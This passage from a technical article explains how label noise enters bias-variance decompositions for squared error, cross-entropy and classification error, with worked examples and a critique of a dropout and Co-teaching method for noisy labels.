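This is 0.20 for one neighbour and 0.056 for ten. It never goes below 0.04, which is the squared bias against the clean conditional. Against the noisy conditional, the bias is zero for every $k$. The appendix of *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser Training* (2025), a paper on training image denoisers with noisy images as targets, separates bias from variance in the same way. Noise that leaves the mean of the targets correct adds only variance, which shrinks with more samples, while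 an error in the mean also adds a bias that more samples do not reduce.

Training error cannot be used to choose $k$. The nearest neighbour of a training input is that input itself, so the training error is always zero when $k=1$. The decomposition does not apply to training error because the label being predicted is also a training label, so the prediction depends on that label's noise. By Tibshirani and Wasserman's formula, the expected gap between training error and error on fresh labels for the same inputs is $2\sigma^2/k$ for nearest neighbours, or $2\sigma^2$ when $k=1$.

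### Least squares

Least squares fits a function with $p$ parameters, such as a weighted sum of $p$ measurements, by minimising the squared error on $n$ training examples. The deviations in the $n$ labels form a random vector with $n$ components, whose expected squared length is $n\sigma^2$. The fit can reproduce only the part of this vector that lies in a $p$-dimensional subspace, and that part has an expected squared length of $p\sigma^2$. Spread over $n$ predictions, the average noise variance at the training inputs is

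$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n}$$

This is exact whether or not the fitted function has the right form. A regression with 10 parameters and 100 examples therefore has an average noise variance of $0.1\,\sigma^2$, the same as averaging the labels of ten neighbours. Tibshirani and Wasserman express this equivalence by saying that $k$-nearest-neighbour averaging has $n/k$ effective parameters.

The variance is higher on new inputs than on the training inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, prove that it equals $\sigma^2 p/(n-p-1)$ on new inputs when the inputs come from a normal distribution and $p < n-1$. The table compares the variance on training inputs and new inputs for 100 examples and a noise variance of 1.

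| Parameters | Noise variance at training inputs | Noise variance at new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 10.0 |

With few parameters, $\sigma^2 p/n$ is a good approximation for both. As the number of parameters approaches the number of examples, the variance on new inputs grows without limit, which causes the error peak described under model size. Rosset and Tibshirani also simulated 50 parameters and 100 examples with other input distributions. The formula remained very accurate for uniform inputs, but the variance was considerably higher for a long-tailed distribution.

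### How much bias is worth accepting

Geman and colleagues illustrate the two extremes with 100 noisy points around a smooth curve, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. A line that joins the points has no bias at the points themselves, but its variance there equals the noise variance, 0.04. A curve chosen without looking at the data has no variance but probably a large bias. The best choice is usually somewhere between the two, and its position depends on the noise.

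For nearest neighbours, suppose that the bias grows in proportion to the number of neighbours and equals $0.01k$, because fruit farther away differs more. The part of the expected loss above the floor is

$$(0.01k)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $k^3 = 5000\,\sigma^2$. The best $k$ is about 17 when $\sigma^2 = 1$ and about 4 when $\sigma^2 = 0.01$.

| $k$ | Squared bias | Variance, $\sigma^2=1$ | Sum | Variance, $\sigma^2=0.01$ | Sum |
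|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.25 | 0.2516 | 0.0025 | **0.0041** |
| 17 | 0.0289 | 0.0588 | **0.0877** | 0.0006 | 0.0295 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.0002 | 0.2502 |

For a given $k$, the squared bias is the same in both settings, but how much bias is acceptable depends on the label noise. At 17 neighbours, a squared bias of 0.0289 is well worth accepting when labels are very noisy, because the variance is only 0.0588. With nearly clean labels, 17 neighbours give seven times the excess loss of four. Without any noise, the best choice in this example would be $k=1$, which has the least bias.

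In practice the buyer doesn't know $\sigma^2$ or the bias, so they would choose $k$ by its error on held-back mangoes. Scoring mistakes that average zero add the same amount to that error for every $k$.

When labels are noisy, low bias is harmful only because of the high variance that comes with it. Geman and colleagues write that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance", but less noisy labels can reduce the variance without raising the bias. Suppose that 17 buyers score every mango independently and the training set records their mean, which reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.0588. Using one neighbour then gives an excess loss of 0.0001 + 0.0588 = 0.0589, with bias as low as before. That is less than 0.0877, the lowest possible with a single score per mango. Averaging over more neighbours raises the bias, but it is easier than collecting 17 times as many scores.

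The variance that noise adds also depends on the kind of model. If sweetness really is a linear function of the measurements, least squares has no bias and a variance of only about $\sigma^2 p/n$. Course slides from IIT Madras compare least squares with one nearest neighbour at a noise variance of 1. When the true function is linear, least squares has an expected loss slightly above 1, while the loss for one neighbour is always above 2. When the true function is cubic, a straight-line fit is biased and its advantage shrinks. According to the slides, one could construct examples in which this bias outweighs the variance of the single neighbour, giving the single neighbour the lower loss.

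### What counts as random

The variances above come from labelling the same inputs again. If the buyer started over with new mangoes, the inputs would change too, and researchers can count that change as part of the variance or leave it out. The choice moves error between bias and variance without altering the total. For a training set with inputs $X$,

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_X\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f \mid X] - f\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias, labels random}} = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}\hat f - f\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias, inputs also random}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_X\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f \mid X]\big)}_{\text{moves into the variance}}$$

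Suppose that $f(x)=x$ and that the prediction at $x=0.5$ is the label of one neighbour, which is equally likely to be at 0.4 or 0.6. If the neighbour's position is fixed and only its label is redrawn, the central prediction is 0.1 away from the truth, so the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is $\sigma^2$. If the position also varies, the central prediction is 0.5, so the squared bias is zero and the variance is $\sigma^2 + 0.01$.

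Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) note in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* that the version with fixed inputs tends to have more bias and less variance. They treat the inputs as random because real datasets rarely come with a second, independent label for each image. They measure variance by training networks on separate halves of CIFAR-10, which differ in images as well as labels. Networks trained on perfectly labelled images would still have some variance by this measure, so label noise cannot account for all of it. Their bias term also differs, because it is the distance from the central prediction to the test labels themselves and so includes the noise floor. Comparing bias and variance across papers therefore requires checking these definitions first.

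The expected loss also depends on the choice of test inputs. According to Curth, much of classical statistics evaluated models at the training inputs with freshly drawn labels. In that setting, any model that fits all its training labels has a bias of zero, a variance of $\sigma^2$ and an expected loss of $2\sigma^2$, no matter how it is built or how many parameters it has. Interpolation therefore always hurts in this setting unless the labels are free of noise.

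On new inputs the result can be worse or better. Curth simulated a curved function of five measurements with 100 training examples. A few neighbours gave lower bias than one, because the nearest example could be some distance away and neighbours on different sides gave a closer average. Raising $k$ from one to ten lowered both bias and variance, and an intermediate $k$ was best even with no noise. The assumption that bias grows as $0.01k$ does not account for this effect. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that for least squares neither the bias nor the variance can be lower on new inputs than on the training inputs. They also show that ridge regression with a heavy penalty has less variance on new inputs, so the least squares result does not hold for every method.

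The result can be better because an interpolating model may treat new inputs differently from training inputs. Curth gives the example of random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. An interpolating forest predicts like a single nearest neighbour on its training data, but it can predict like an average of several neighbours on new inputs. Her earlier paper with two colleagues, *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), proposes an effective number of parameters based on the variance formula, calculated separately for training inputs and new ones. A perfect fit to noisy labels fixes the predictions only at the training inputs. Elsewhere, the noise variance depends on how many labels each prediction averages over.

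## Cross-entropy: bias measured against the noisy label distribution

For cross-entropy, the mean of the models' predictions no longer works as the central prediction. *Bias/Variance Decompositions for Likelihood-Based Estimators* (Heskes, 1998) derives the central prediction that allows the expected loss to be split exactly into noise, bias and variance. The bias is then the distance from the noisy conditional label distribution to this central prediction. *Compressing Features for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of decomposition to conclude that low bias is a sign of overfitting when labels are noisy. Whether that conclusion holds depends on which distribution the bias is measured against and which models are averaged.

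### The decomposition

Fix an input with noisy conditional $\tilde p$, and let $q^D_k$ be the probability that a model trained on the training set $D$ gives to class $k$. The expected cross-entropy over fresh labels and training sets is

$$-\sum_k \tilde p_k\, \mathbb{E}_D \log q^D_k$$

The training sets enter this expression only through the average logarithm of each class probability. Exponentiating that average gives the geometric mean of the models' probabilities for class $k$. The geometric means for all the classes add up to a number $Z$, which is below 1 unless all the models agree, and dividing by $Z$ turns them into probabilities:

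$$\bar q_k = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\mathbb{E}_D \log q^D_k\right), \qquad Z = \sum_k \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_D \log q^D_k\right)$$

This normalised geometric mean is the central prediction. By its definition, $\mathbb{E}_D \log q^D_k = \log \bar q_k + \log Z$, so the expected loss becomes

$$-\sum_k \tilde p_k \log \bar q_k - \log Z$$

The sum is the noisy cross-entropy of a single prediction, $\bar q$, which splits into the entropy of the noisy conditional and a KL divergence. The same substitution shows what $-\log Z$ is. Writing $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b)$ for the divergence from $a$ to $b$,

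$$\mathbb{E}_D\, \mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,q^D) = \sum_k \bar q_k\left(\log \bar q_k - \mathbb{E}_D\log q^D_k\right) = -\log Z$$

Putting the pieces together,

$$\underbrace{-\sum_k \tilde p_k\, \mathbb{E}_D \log q^D_k}_{\text{expected loss}} = \underbrace{-\sum_k \tilde p_k \log \tilde p_k}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\bar q)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,q^D)}_{\text{variance}}$$

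The geometric mean also has a justification of its own. A central prediction should be as close as possible to the individual models, and for any candidate $a$ the average divergence to the models is

$$\mathbb{E}_D\,\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,q^D) = \mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,\bar q) - \log Z$$

This is smallest when $a = \bar q$. The same criterion gives the ordinary mean for squared error. The labels are averaged in the ordinary way under both losses, giving $\tilde p$, because cross-entropy is linear in the label and logarithmic only in the prediction. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (Pfau, 2025) gives a short proof for a family of losses that includes squared error and the KL divergence. In his later paper, Heskes proves that for an asymmetric loss, no other order of the two arguments in each divergence gives an exact split of this kind.

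### A worked example

Suppose 20% of annotators would label a photograph of a cat as a dog, so the noisy label distribution for that image is 0.8 cat and 0.2 dog. Suppose also that two equally likely training sets produce one model that predicts (0.95, 0.05) and another that predicts (0.5, 0.5).

The geometric means are $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.5} = 0.689$ for cat and $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.5} = 0.158$ for dog. Dividing by their sum, $Z = 0.847$, gives the central prediction (0.813, 0.187). With two classes, averaging the log-odds gives the same answer. The first model's odds for cat are 19 to 1 and the second's are even, so the average log-odds are half of $\log 19$, and the central odds are about 4.4 to 1.

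| Term | Scored against the noisy conditional | Scored against the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.500 | 0 |
| Bias | 0.0006 | 0.207 |
| Variance | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Expected loss | 0.667 | 0.372 |

Both columns use the same models, so the variance is the same, but the bias depends on the target. The central prediction almost matches the annotators' probabilities, so its bias against the noisy conditional is tiny and the probability it gives to "cat" is well below 1. (The terms in the last column add up to 0.372 before rounding.)

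If the bias against the noisy conditional were zero, the central prediction would equal the noisy conditional. When one class is certainly correct and annotators get it wrong with probability $\delta$, the bias against the clean conditional would then be $-\log(1-\delta)$, which is 0.105 at 10% noise, 0.223 at 20% and 0.511 at 40%.

With the ordinary mean, the variance would depend on the test label. In the example, this mean is (0.725, 0.275), and the average loss of the two models exceeds its loss by 0.051 if the test label is "cat" and by 0.553 if it is "dog". If we called that excess the variance, it would average 0.151 over the annotators' labels and drop to 0.051 once someone corrected them to "cat", although the models had not changed. Heskes therefore requires that the variance not depend on the target, and the geometric mean is the choice that meets this requirement.

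### Memorised labels add variance

Now suppose that every network memorises the photograph's label in its training set and gives that label a probability of 0.99. The label is "cat" in 80% of training sets and "dog" in 20%. The central prediction then gives cat a probability of 0.94, which is higher than the 0.80 probability that an annotator labels the photograph "cat".

The bias is 0.11 against the noisy label distribution and 0.06 against the correct label. The variance is 0.87 in both cases, which is 93% of the expected clean loss of 0.93. If the networks become even more confident and give the memorised label a probability of 0.999, the clean bias falls to 0.02 and the variance rises to 1.37. The variance can keep growing because cross-entropy has no upper limit.

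A network that always predicted the noisy conditional would have no bias relative to it and no variance. Its clean loss would be 0.22, about a quarter of the memorising networks' loss. When the average is over training sets, a network that overfits this photograph therefore has a higher bias relative to the noisy conditional than one that does not.

### Estimating the terms

Measuring bias and variance takes many trained networks. Yang and colleagues split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into five sets of 10,000, trained a network on each with cross-entropy, and repeated this for four random splits. For each test image, they calculated a central prediction by averaging the logarithms of the predicted probabilities and normalising the result. The variance was the mean KL divergence from this central prediction to the individual predictions, and subtracting it from the loss gave the bias.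 As they included more splits, their variance estimate rose and their bias estimate fell. With few networks, the variance estimate is too small because the central prediction is, by definition, the one closest to those particular networks' predictions.

Researchers still measure the terms this way. *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026), a paper on combining separately trained networks into one, draws 20 training sets of each size and, like Yang and colleagues, measures the bias against the test labels themselves.

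It is easier to estimate bias and variance by training repeatedly on a single training set and changing only the random starting values. Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling over Classifiers*, prove that this underestimates the variance and overestimates the bias by the same amount, which is the average divergence from the overall central prediction to the central prediction for each training set. With noisy labels the error can be large, because every network is trained on the same wrong labels. If an image is wrongly labelled "dog" and ten networks all memorise that label, their predictions agree, and the mistake counts entirely as bias.

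Gupta and colleagues measured the size of the problem on subsets of CIFAR-10 with 1,000 and 2,500 images, where they had enough separate subsets to calculate the true bias and variance. Resampling the training set with replacement gave much better estimates than reusing one set, but it still underestimated the variance and overestimated the bias.

### The argument against low bias

Chen and colleagues apply the decomposition to a single network trained with dropout, which sets a random selection of a layer's features to zero at every training step. The random selection is called a mask. A network with dropout contains a different model for every mask, and the training loss averages the cross-entropy over the masks. Writing $q^M$ for the prediction under mask $M$, their Theorem 1 states that the expected loss at a given input is

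$$\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\bar q) + \mathbb{E}_M\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,q^M) + \text{constant}$$

Here $\bar q$ is the normalised geometric mean of the predictions under all masks. The constant is the entropy of the noisy conditional. This is the same formula as before, with masks in place of training sets.

Chen and colleagues interpret the first term, the bias, as a measure of how closely the averaged model fits the noisy labels. Low bias would be desirable if the labels were clean, but with noisy labels, they write, "we do not expect low bias", since it would indicate overfitting. They rely instead on early stopping and on the second term, the variance, which is part of the training loss. To keep the variance low, the network has to make similar predictions whichever features are masked. They expect predictions made under different masks to agree more often on real patterns in the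 images than on what the network has learned from wrong labels, so encouraging agreement should weaken the influence of wrong labels.

In this formula, a network without dropout has no variance because it makes only one prediction per input. The geometric mean is then that same prediction, and the divergence between them is zero. Training can therefore lower the loss only by reducing the bias, which Chen and colleagues say easily leads to overfitting. They also warn against too much variance, because dropout masks that have little in common leave the network nothing consistent to learn.

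### Dropout and Nested Dropout

Chen and colleagues compare two kinds of mask. Ordinary dropout removes each feature with the same probability. Nested Dropout keeps the first $k$ features and removes the rest, drawing a new $k$ at every step with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{k^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A small $\sigma$ makes small values of $k$ more likely. The first features survive nearly every mask, so the network does best by putting the most useful information there. Chen and colleagues prove that, if the features are interchangeable before masking, the information a masked feature carries about the label never increases from one position to the next.

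The effect appears in a regression experiment where a small network was trained for 100,000 passes on 64 points drawn around the line $y = x$ with a noise variance of 1. The ordinary network fitted the noise. The network with Nested Dropout came close to the true line when it used only its first feature or its first ten, but overfitted when it used a hundred. With ordinary dropout, the network fitted the noise more closely as the drop rate fell from 90% to 30%.

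For classification, Chen and colleagues add a second stage based on Co-teaching, which trains two networks side by side. In every batch, each network picks the examples on which it has the smallest loss for the other to learn from, since a small loss suggests that the label is correct. This selection works only if the networks are already fairly accurate, so Chen and colleagues first train both to convergence with dropout. They then fine-tune the networks with Co-teaching, keeping dropout on, and average their outputs.

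### What the method achieved

On Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs from shopping websites with about 38.5% of the labels wrong, Nested Dropout with Co-teaching reached 75.0% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. DivideMix, one of the best methods at the time, reached 74.8%. Nested Dropout alone reached 73.2%, and ordinary cross-entropy training reached 69.2%. The last two results are not strictly comparable, because Chen and colleagues trained on a class-balanced subset and used mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

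ANIMAL-10N gives a cleaner comparison. It has 50,000 training photographs of ten easily confused animals, and an estimated 8% of the labels are wrong. Chen and colleagues used no data augmentation on it.

| Training | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy after Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.4% | 82.2% |
| Nested Dropout | 81.3% | 84.1% |
| Dropout | 81.6% | 84.5% |

The best earlier result in their comparison was 83.4%. Dropout added about two points with or without Co-teaching, and ordinary dropout did slightly better than Nested Dropout, the ordered kind. Networks trained with Nested Dropout performed best with about 13 to 21 of their 4,096 features on average.

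Much of the gain in the last column seems to come from averaging two networks. In one test on ANIMAL-10N, Chen and colleagues made Co-teaching discard at least half of each batch, though only 8% of the labels were wrong. Accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 81.0% for a single network with the same setting and 84.1% with a well-chosen discard rate. They attribute the gain over the single network to averaging, not to the exchange of examples. Gupta and colleagues prove that, under the KL divergence, averaging the probabilities of independently trained models never increases their variance. The benefit of averaging two networks is therefore consistent with the view that variance causes the harm.

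### Masks are not training sets

Theorem 1 is correct, but its variance measures how much one network's predictions differ between dropout masks. Label noise adds variance between networks trained on different sets of labels, and networks without dropout still have plenty of it. The networks that memorise the label on the cat photograph have a variance of 0.87 across training sets, but Chen and colleagues' formula gives them a variance of zero.

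The result of Gupta and colleagues shows that averaging over masks while holding the training set fixed moves the missing variance into the bias. For the memorising networks, the bias in Theorem 1 is 0.43 when the recorded label is "cat" and 3.19 when it is "dog". Its average over training sets is 0.98, the sum of the 0.11 and 0.87 from before. Memorising networks therefore have a high bias as the theorem defines it, and a low bias would rule out memorisation on this photograph.

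Adding variance with dropout also doesn't necessarily reduce the pull of the bias. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) includes a proof that the ratio of bias to variance under the KL divergence can take any positive value, even for a collection of models whose average prediction is perfectly calibrated. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether random masks help, as with the two-point gain on ANIMAL-10N.

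### Copying labels and learning their probabilities

The argument makes sense if we measure bias against the observed labels instead of the noisy conditional distribution. In training, each photograph usually appears with a single recorded label $\tilde y$. If we treat that label as certain, the noise term disappears and the bias is $-\log \bar q_{\tilde y}$. For a cat labelled "dog", low bias then means confidently predicting "dog", so low bias against the observed labels means memorising them, including the wrong ones.

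A network can come close to the noisy conditional without memorising any label. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, distinguish memorising labels from matching the noisy conditional by measuring how much information a network's predictions carry about the recorded label once the correct class is known, as a share of the most they could carry. If the noise depends only on the correct class, a network whose predictions do not depend on which particular labels are wrong scores zero in expectation, even if it reproduces the noisy conditional exactly.

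They trained small networks on MNIST in 89 runs with different kinds and rates of noise. On the training set, the measure rose as the networks reproduced more of the wrong labels. On held-out images with freshly drawn noisy labels, it stayed near zero, because knowing the errors in one set of labels doesn't help predict the errors in another. The study covers one simple type of network and artificial noise, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but the measure is zero by definition for networks that ignore the particular errors.

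### When zero bias still gives the right class

Symmetric noise below the $(K-1)/K$ threshold keeps the class probabilities in the same order, so a network with zero bias against the noisy label distribution is underconfident but still picks the right class.

This applies to the artificial noise in Chen and colleagues' own experiments. With 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, ordinary cross-entropy training reached 79.4% accuracy, and Nested Dropout with Co-teaching reached 91.9%. With 40% asymmetric noise, where for example some trucks are labeled "automobile" and some deer "horse", the figures were 85.0% and 93.0%. In both cases the correct class is still the most common label, as long as each image clearly belongs to one class. The lost accuracy must therefore come from fitting a finite set of labels, as with Zhang and colleagues' networks. Part of the recovery comes from mixup, which Chen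 and colleagues also used here. Mixup alone reached 87.1% with 50% symmetric noise.

Their definition of symmetric noise needs a correction because it replaces a label only with other classes. Under that definition, a 90% noise rate on CIFAR-10 would reach the threshold, and no method could beat guessing. Nested Dropout with Co-teaching got 55.0% accuracy at that rate, so the replacement labels must have included the correct class, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. About 81% of the labels were therefore wrong.

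Zero bias against the noisy conditional does harm accuracy when the correct class is not the most common label, as with the wolves that most annotators call dogs. Baygorrea and Gomes replaced every label on a set of digit images with a wrong digit, chosen at random. The noisy conditional then gives the correct digit a probability of zero and each of the others one ninth. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% that guessing would give. The networks had learned which digit each image was not, so their predictions still carried information about the correct digit. The harm here comes from the noisy conditional itself, and fitting it less closely would help.

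### The Co-teaching theorem

Chen and colleagues also extend their decomposition to Co-teaching, modeling its selection of examples by multiplying the student network's loss by the teacher network's probability for the recorded label. Their Theorem 3 states that, under certain conditions, this gives a smaller bias and a larger variance than Theorem 1. They argue that both changes protect against overfitting because the bias then has less influence on training. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Theorem 1, where a smaller bias means a closer fit to the noisy labels.

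The proof also has errors. It assumes that $\sum_k q_k^{t_k}$ is at most 1, where $t_k$ and $q_k$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for class $k$. Raising a probability to a power between 0 and 1 never makes it smaller, so the sum is at least 1. With $t = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $q = (0.8, 0.2)$, it is 1.34. Another step replaces the product in $\exp(t_k \log \bar q_k)$ with the sum $t_k + \log \bar q_k$, which gives a different function. Finally, the condition for the smaller bias requires the teacher's probability for each label that annotators might record to be at least as large as a kind of average over all the classes. If annotators might record any class, this can hold only when the teacher gives every class the same probability.

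A simpler calculation shows what the weighting does. The student's expected loss is $-\sum_k \tilde p_k t_k \log q_k$, which is proportional to the cross-entropy against a new target:

$$r_k = \frac{\tilde p_k\, t_k}{\sum_j \tilde p_j\, t_j}$$

The decomposition holds with $r$ in place of $\tilde p$. For the cat photograph, a teacher that predicts (0.9, 0.1) turns the noisy conditional of (0.8, 0.2) into a target of (0.973, 0.027). A student that fits this target perfectly has a bias of 0.24 against the noisy conditional and 0.03 against the clean one. Without the teacher, these biases would be 0 and 0.22. In this case, selecting examples raises the noisy bias and lowers the clean bias. This is the reverse of the claim in Theorem 3, but it agrees with Chen and colleagues' original suspicion of low noisy bias.

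The result depends on the teacher. If the teacher has memorised the label "dog" and predicts it with a probability of 0.99, the target becomes (0.04, 0.96) and the student learns the wrong class. This is a good reason to train both networks with dropout before they start selecting examples for each other.

### Choosing among biased models

The part of the argument that still holds is that a model trained on noisy labels should not aim to match the training labels perfectly or, if its probabilities matter, the noisy label distribution. However, raising the bias does not necessarily improve the model, because a prediction can move away from the noisy conditional distribution in more than one direction. The table compares four networks on the cat photograph, and its last column gives the expected loss against the correct label.

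| Probability given to "cat" | Bias against noisy conditional | Bias against clean conditional | Variance | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always 0.8 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Always 0.964 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 if recorded as "cat", otherwise 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

A network that always outputs 0.5 and one that always outputs 0.964 have the same bias against the noisy conditional, but the first output gives no information about the photograph and the second is nearly right. They can be distinguished only by comparing them with the clean target. Chen and colleagues have access to it because they tune the drop rate, the $\sigma$ of Nested Dropout and the share of examples to discard on a validation set with correct labels.

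With only noisy validation labels, the choice of network depends on the measure. Noisy accuracy is lower for the memorising network, which disagrees with a fresh label 32% of the time, than for a network that always predicts "cat", which disagrees 20% of the time. Noisy accuracy is the same for predictions of 0.8 and 0.964, because both pick the same class. Noisy cross-entropy is lower for 0.8, as it was for the frog.

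## Classification error: when noise changes a decision

The networks that memorise the cat photograph's label have a very high cross-entropy, yet they pick the right class in 80% of training sets. Most users of a classifier care about how many answers it gets wrong. Label noise changes that number only when it changes the class a model ranks first, which also makes the number harder to split into noise, bias and variance.

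### Why the terms do not add up

Heskes defines a clean decomposition as one that splits the expected loss into the sum of noise, bias and variance. The noise depends only on the labels, the variance depends only on the predictions, and the bias is the loss between one central label and one central prediction. Squared error and cross-entropy can both be split this way. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, a 2023 paper on combining models, still listed the exact conditions for a clean decomposition as an open question.

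In his 2025 paper, Heskes answers it for continuous losses that are zero only when the prediction equals the label. Apart from an invertible change of scale, the only such losses with a clean decomposition are Bregman divergences. A Bregman divergence starts from a convex function $A$ and measures the gap between the value of $A$ at the label $t$ and the tangent to $A$ drawn at the prediction $y$:

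$$A(t) - A(y) - A'(y)\,(t-y)$$

With $A(y) = y^2$ this is the squared error $(t-y)^2$, and a different choice of $A$ gives the KL divergence.

For a fixed label, a clean decomposition makes the expected loss minus the variance equal to the bias. If the models' predictions change but their central prediction doesn't, this difference must stay the same for every possible label. Heskes shows that the part of the loss involving both label and prediction must then be a function of the label times a function of the prediction, or a sum of such products. This part is $-2ty$ for squared error and $-t \log y$ for cross-entropy. The absolute error between two numbers can't be written this way.

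Classification error jumps from 0 to 1, so it is not continuous in the ordinary sense, but a small example shows the same failure. Suppose 60% of models call a photograph a cat and 40% call it a dog. The expected error is 0.4 if the label is "cat" and 0.6 if it is "dog". If the variance doesn't depend on the label, it is the same in both cases, so the bias must differ by 0.2. But the bias is the error of a single central prediction, which is 0 for one label and 1 for the other, so it differs by 1.

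### Variance that helps

Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition for Zero-One and Squared Loss*, kept the natural definitions of bias and variance, but his terms do not simply add up to the expected error. The main prediction is the central prediction under the chosen loss. For classification error, it is the class that the models predict most often. The bias $B$ is the loss of the main prediction against the most probable label, so it is either 0 or 1 at each input. The variance $\pi$ is the share of models that differ from the main prediction. The noise $N$ is the chance that a fresh label differs from the most probable one.

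For two classes, with $P$ the share of models that pick the most probable label, Domingos proves that

$$\text{expected error} = (2P-1)\,N + B + (1-2B)\,\pi$$

When the main prediction is right, $B$ is 0 and variance adds to the error. When it is wrong, $B$ is 1 and variance reduces the error, because with two classes any model that disagrees with a wrong prediction is right. If 60% of models call the cat a dog, the main prediction is wrong, but 40% of models are right. The expected error against the correct label is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, compared with 1 for a more stable learner that always answers "dog".

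The noise term can change sign too. If annotators mislabel 20% of such cats, the same models have an expected error of 0.56 against the recorded labels but 0.60 against the correct ones, because a wrong label matches what most of the models predict. With squared error, noise in the test labels always adds to the expected loss.

With more than two classes, departing from a wrong main prediction helps only if the model picks the right class. If 40% of models depart from a wrong main prediction in a ten-class problem and spread evenly over the other nine classes, only 4.4% of the models are right. Domingos concludes that, other things being equal, the tolerance for variance falls as the number of classes grows.

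Variance lowers the error on some inputs and raises it on others, so average bias and average variance do not determine the average error. Suppose two learners each have a wrong main prediction on one input and a right one on another. If 40% of the first learner's models depart from the main prediction on the first input and none do on the second, its average error is (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3. If 40% of the second learner's models depart on the second input and none do on the first, its average error is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. Both learners have an average bias of 0.5 and an average variance of 0.2. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a study of how AI models' errors change with intelligence and task difficulty, cites this problem as its reason for not computing the share of error due to variance under classification error.

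Other definitions have drawbacks too. Kohavi and Wolpert, in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* (1996), obtain terms that add up and a variance that is never negative, but Domingos objects that their bias is not zero even for the best possible classifier. Gareth James instead uses two sets of terms. As *A unifying approach on bias and variance analysis for classification* (2021) explains, his bias and variance keep their usual meanings, while a separate "systematic effect" and "variance effect" add up to the error. The variance effect can be negative, which corresponds to the minus sign in Domingos's decomposition.

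### An exact formula for two classes

In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) derives a formula for the excess risk from these definitions. Let $\eta$ be the probability that the label at an input is class 1. If the labels contain errors, $\eta$ is the probability that the recorded label, rather than the true one, is class 1, and the excess risk is a classifier's error rate on recorded labels minus the lowest rate any classifier could reach.

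Suppose $\eta$ is 0.8. Answering "class 1" disagrees with a fresh label 20% of the time, and answering "class 0" disagrees 80% of the time. Picking the wrong class therefore costs an extra 0.6, which is $|2\eta-1|$. To get the excess risk at this input, multiply that cost by the share of models that pick the less likely class. This share is $\pi$ if the main prediction is right and $1-\pi$ if it is wrong, and $B+(1-2B)\pi$ covers both cases. Averaging over inputs gives

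$$\text{excess risk} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,|2\eta-1|\,\big(B + (1-2B)\,\pi\big)\Big]$$

The formula is exact for two classes, and for more classes Nikolaou proves upper and lower bounds. Variance does little harm where $\eta$ is near one half, because both answers are almost equally good there. Under symmetric noise on inputs whose true class is certain, $|2\eta-1|$ equals the shrinking factor $s$, so dividing the excess risk by $s$ gives the clean error.

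### Nearest neighbours as classifiers

With a large training set, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier effectively copies a fresh label from the same annotators. Suppose every input has one certain class and annotators flip 20% of labels. The classifier then predicts the right class in 80% of training sets, so $B = 0$ and $\pi = 0.2$, and its excess risk is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. It disagrees with 32% of recorded test labels, compared with 20% for the best classifier, because the neighbour's label and the test label can each be wrong. Its error against the correct labels is 20%.

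Letting several neighbours vote makes a wrong answer much less likely, because the vote is wrong only when most of their labels are wrong. The table gives the limits for a very large training set and compares them with the squared error from averaging the same labels.

| Neighbours | Clean classification error | Excess risk on recorded labels | Squared error against the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
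| 1 | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.062 | 0.093 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.035 | 0.072 |
| 9 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.058 |

Classification error has no floor like the 0.04 for squared error, because an 80% vote and a unanimous vote give the same answer. The chance of a wrong vote falls exponentially with the number of neighbours $k$, whereas the variance of the average falls only as $1/k$.

For the wolves that 60% of annotators record as dogs, voting among neighbours makes errors more common, just as collecting more labels does. A vote of nine calls such a wolf a dog 73% of the time. The vote reduces variance around the main prediction, "dog". This lowers the error measured against recorded labels but raises the error measured against correct labels, because the only right answers were the predictions that differed from "dog".

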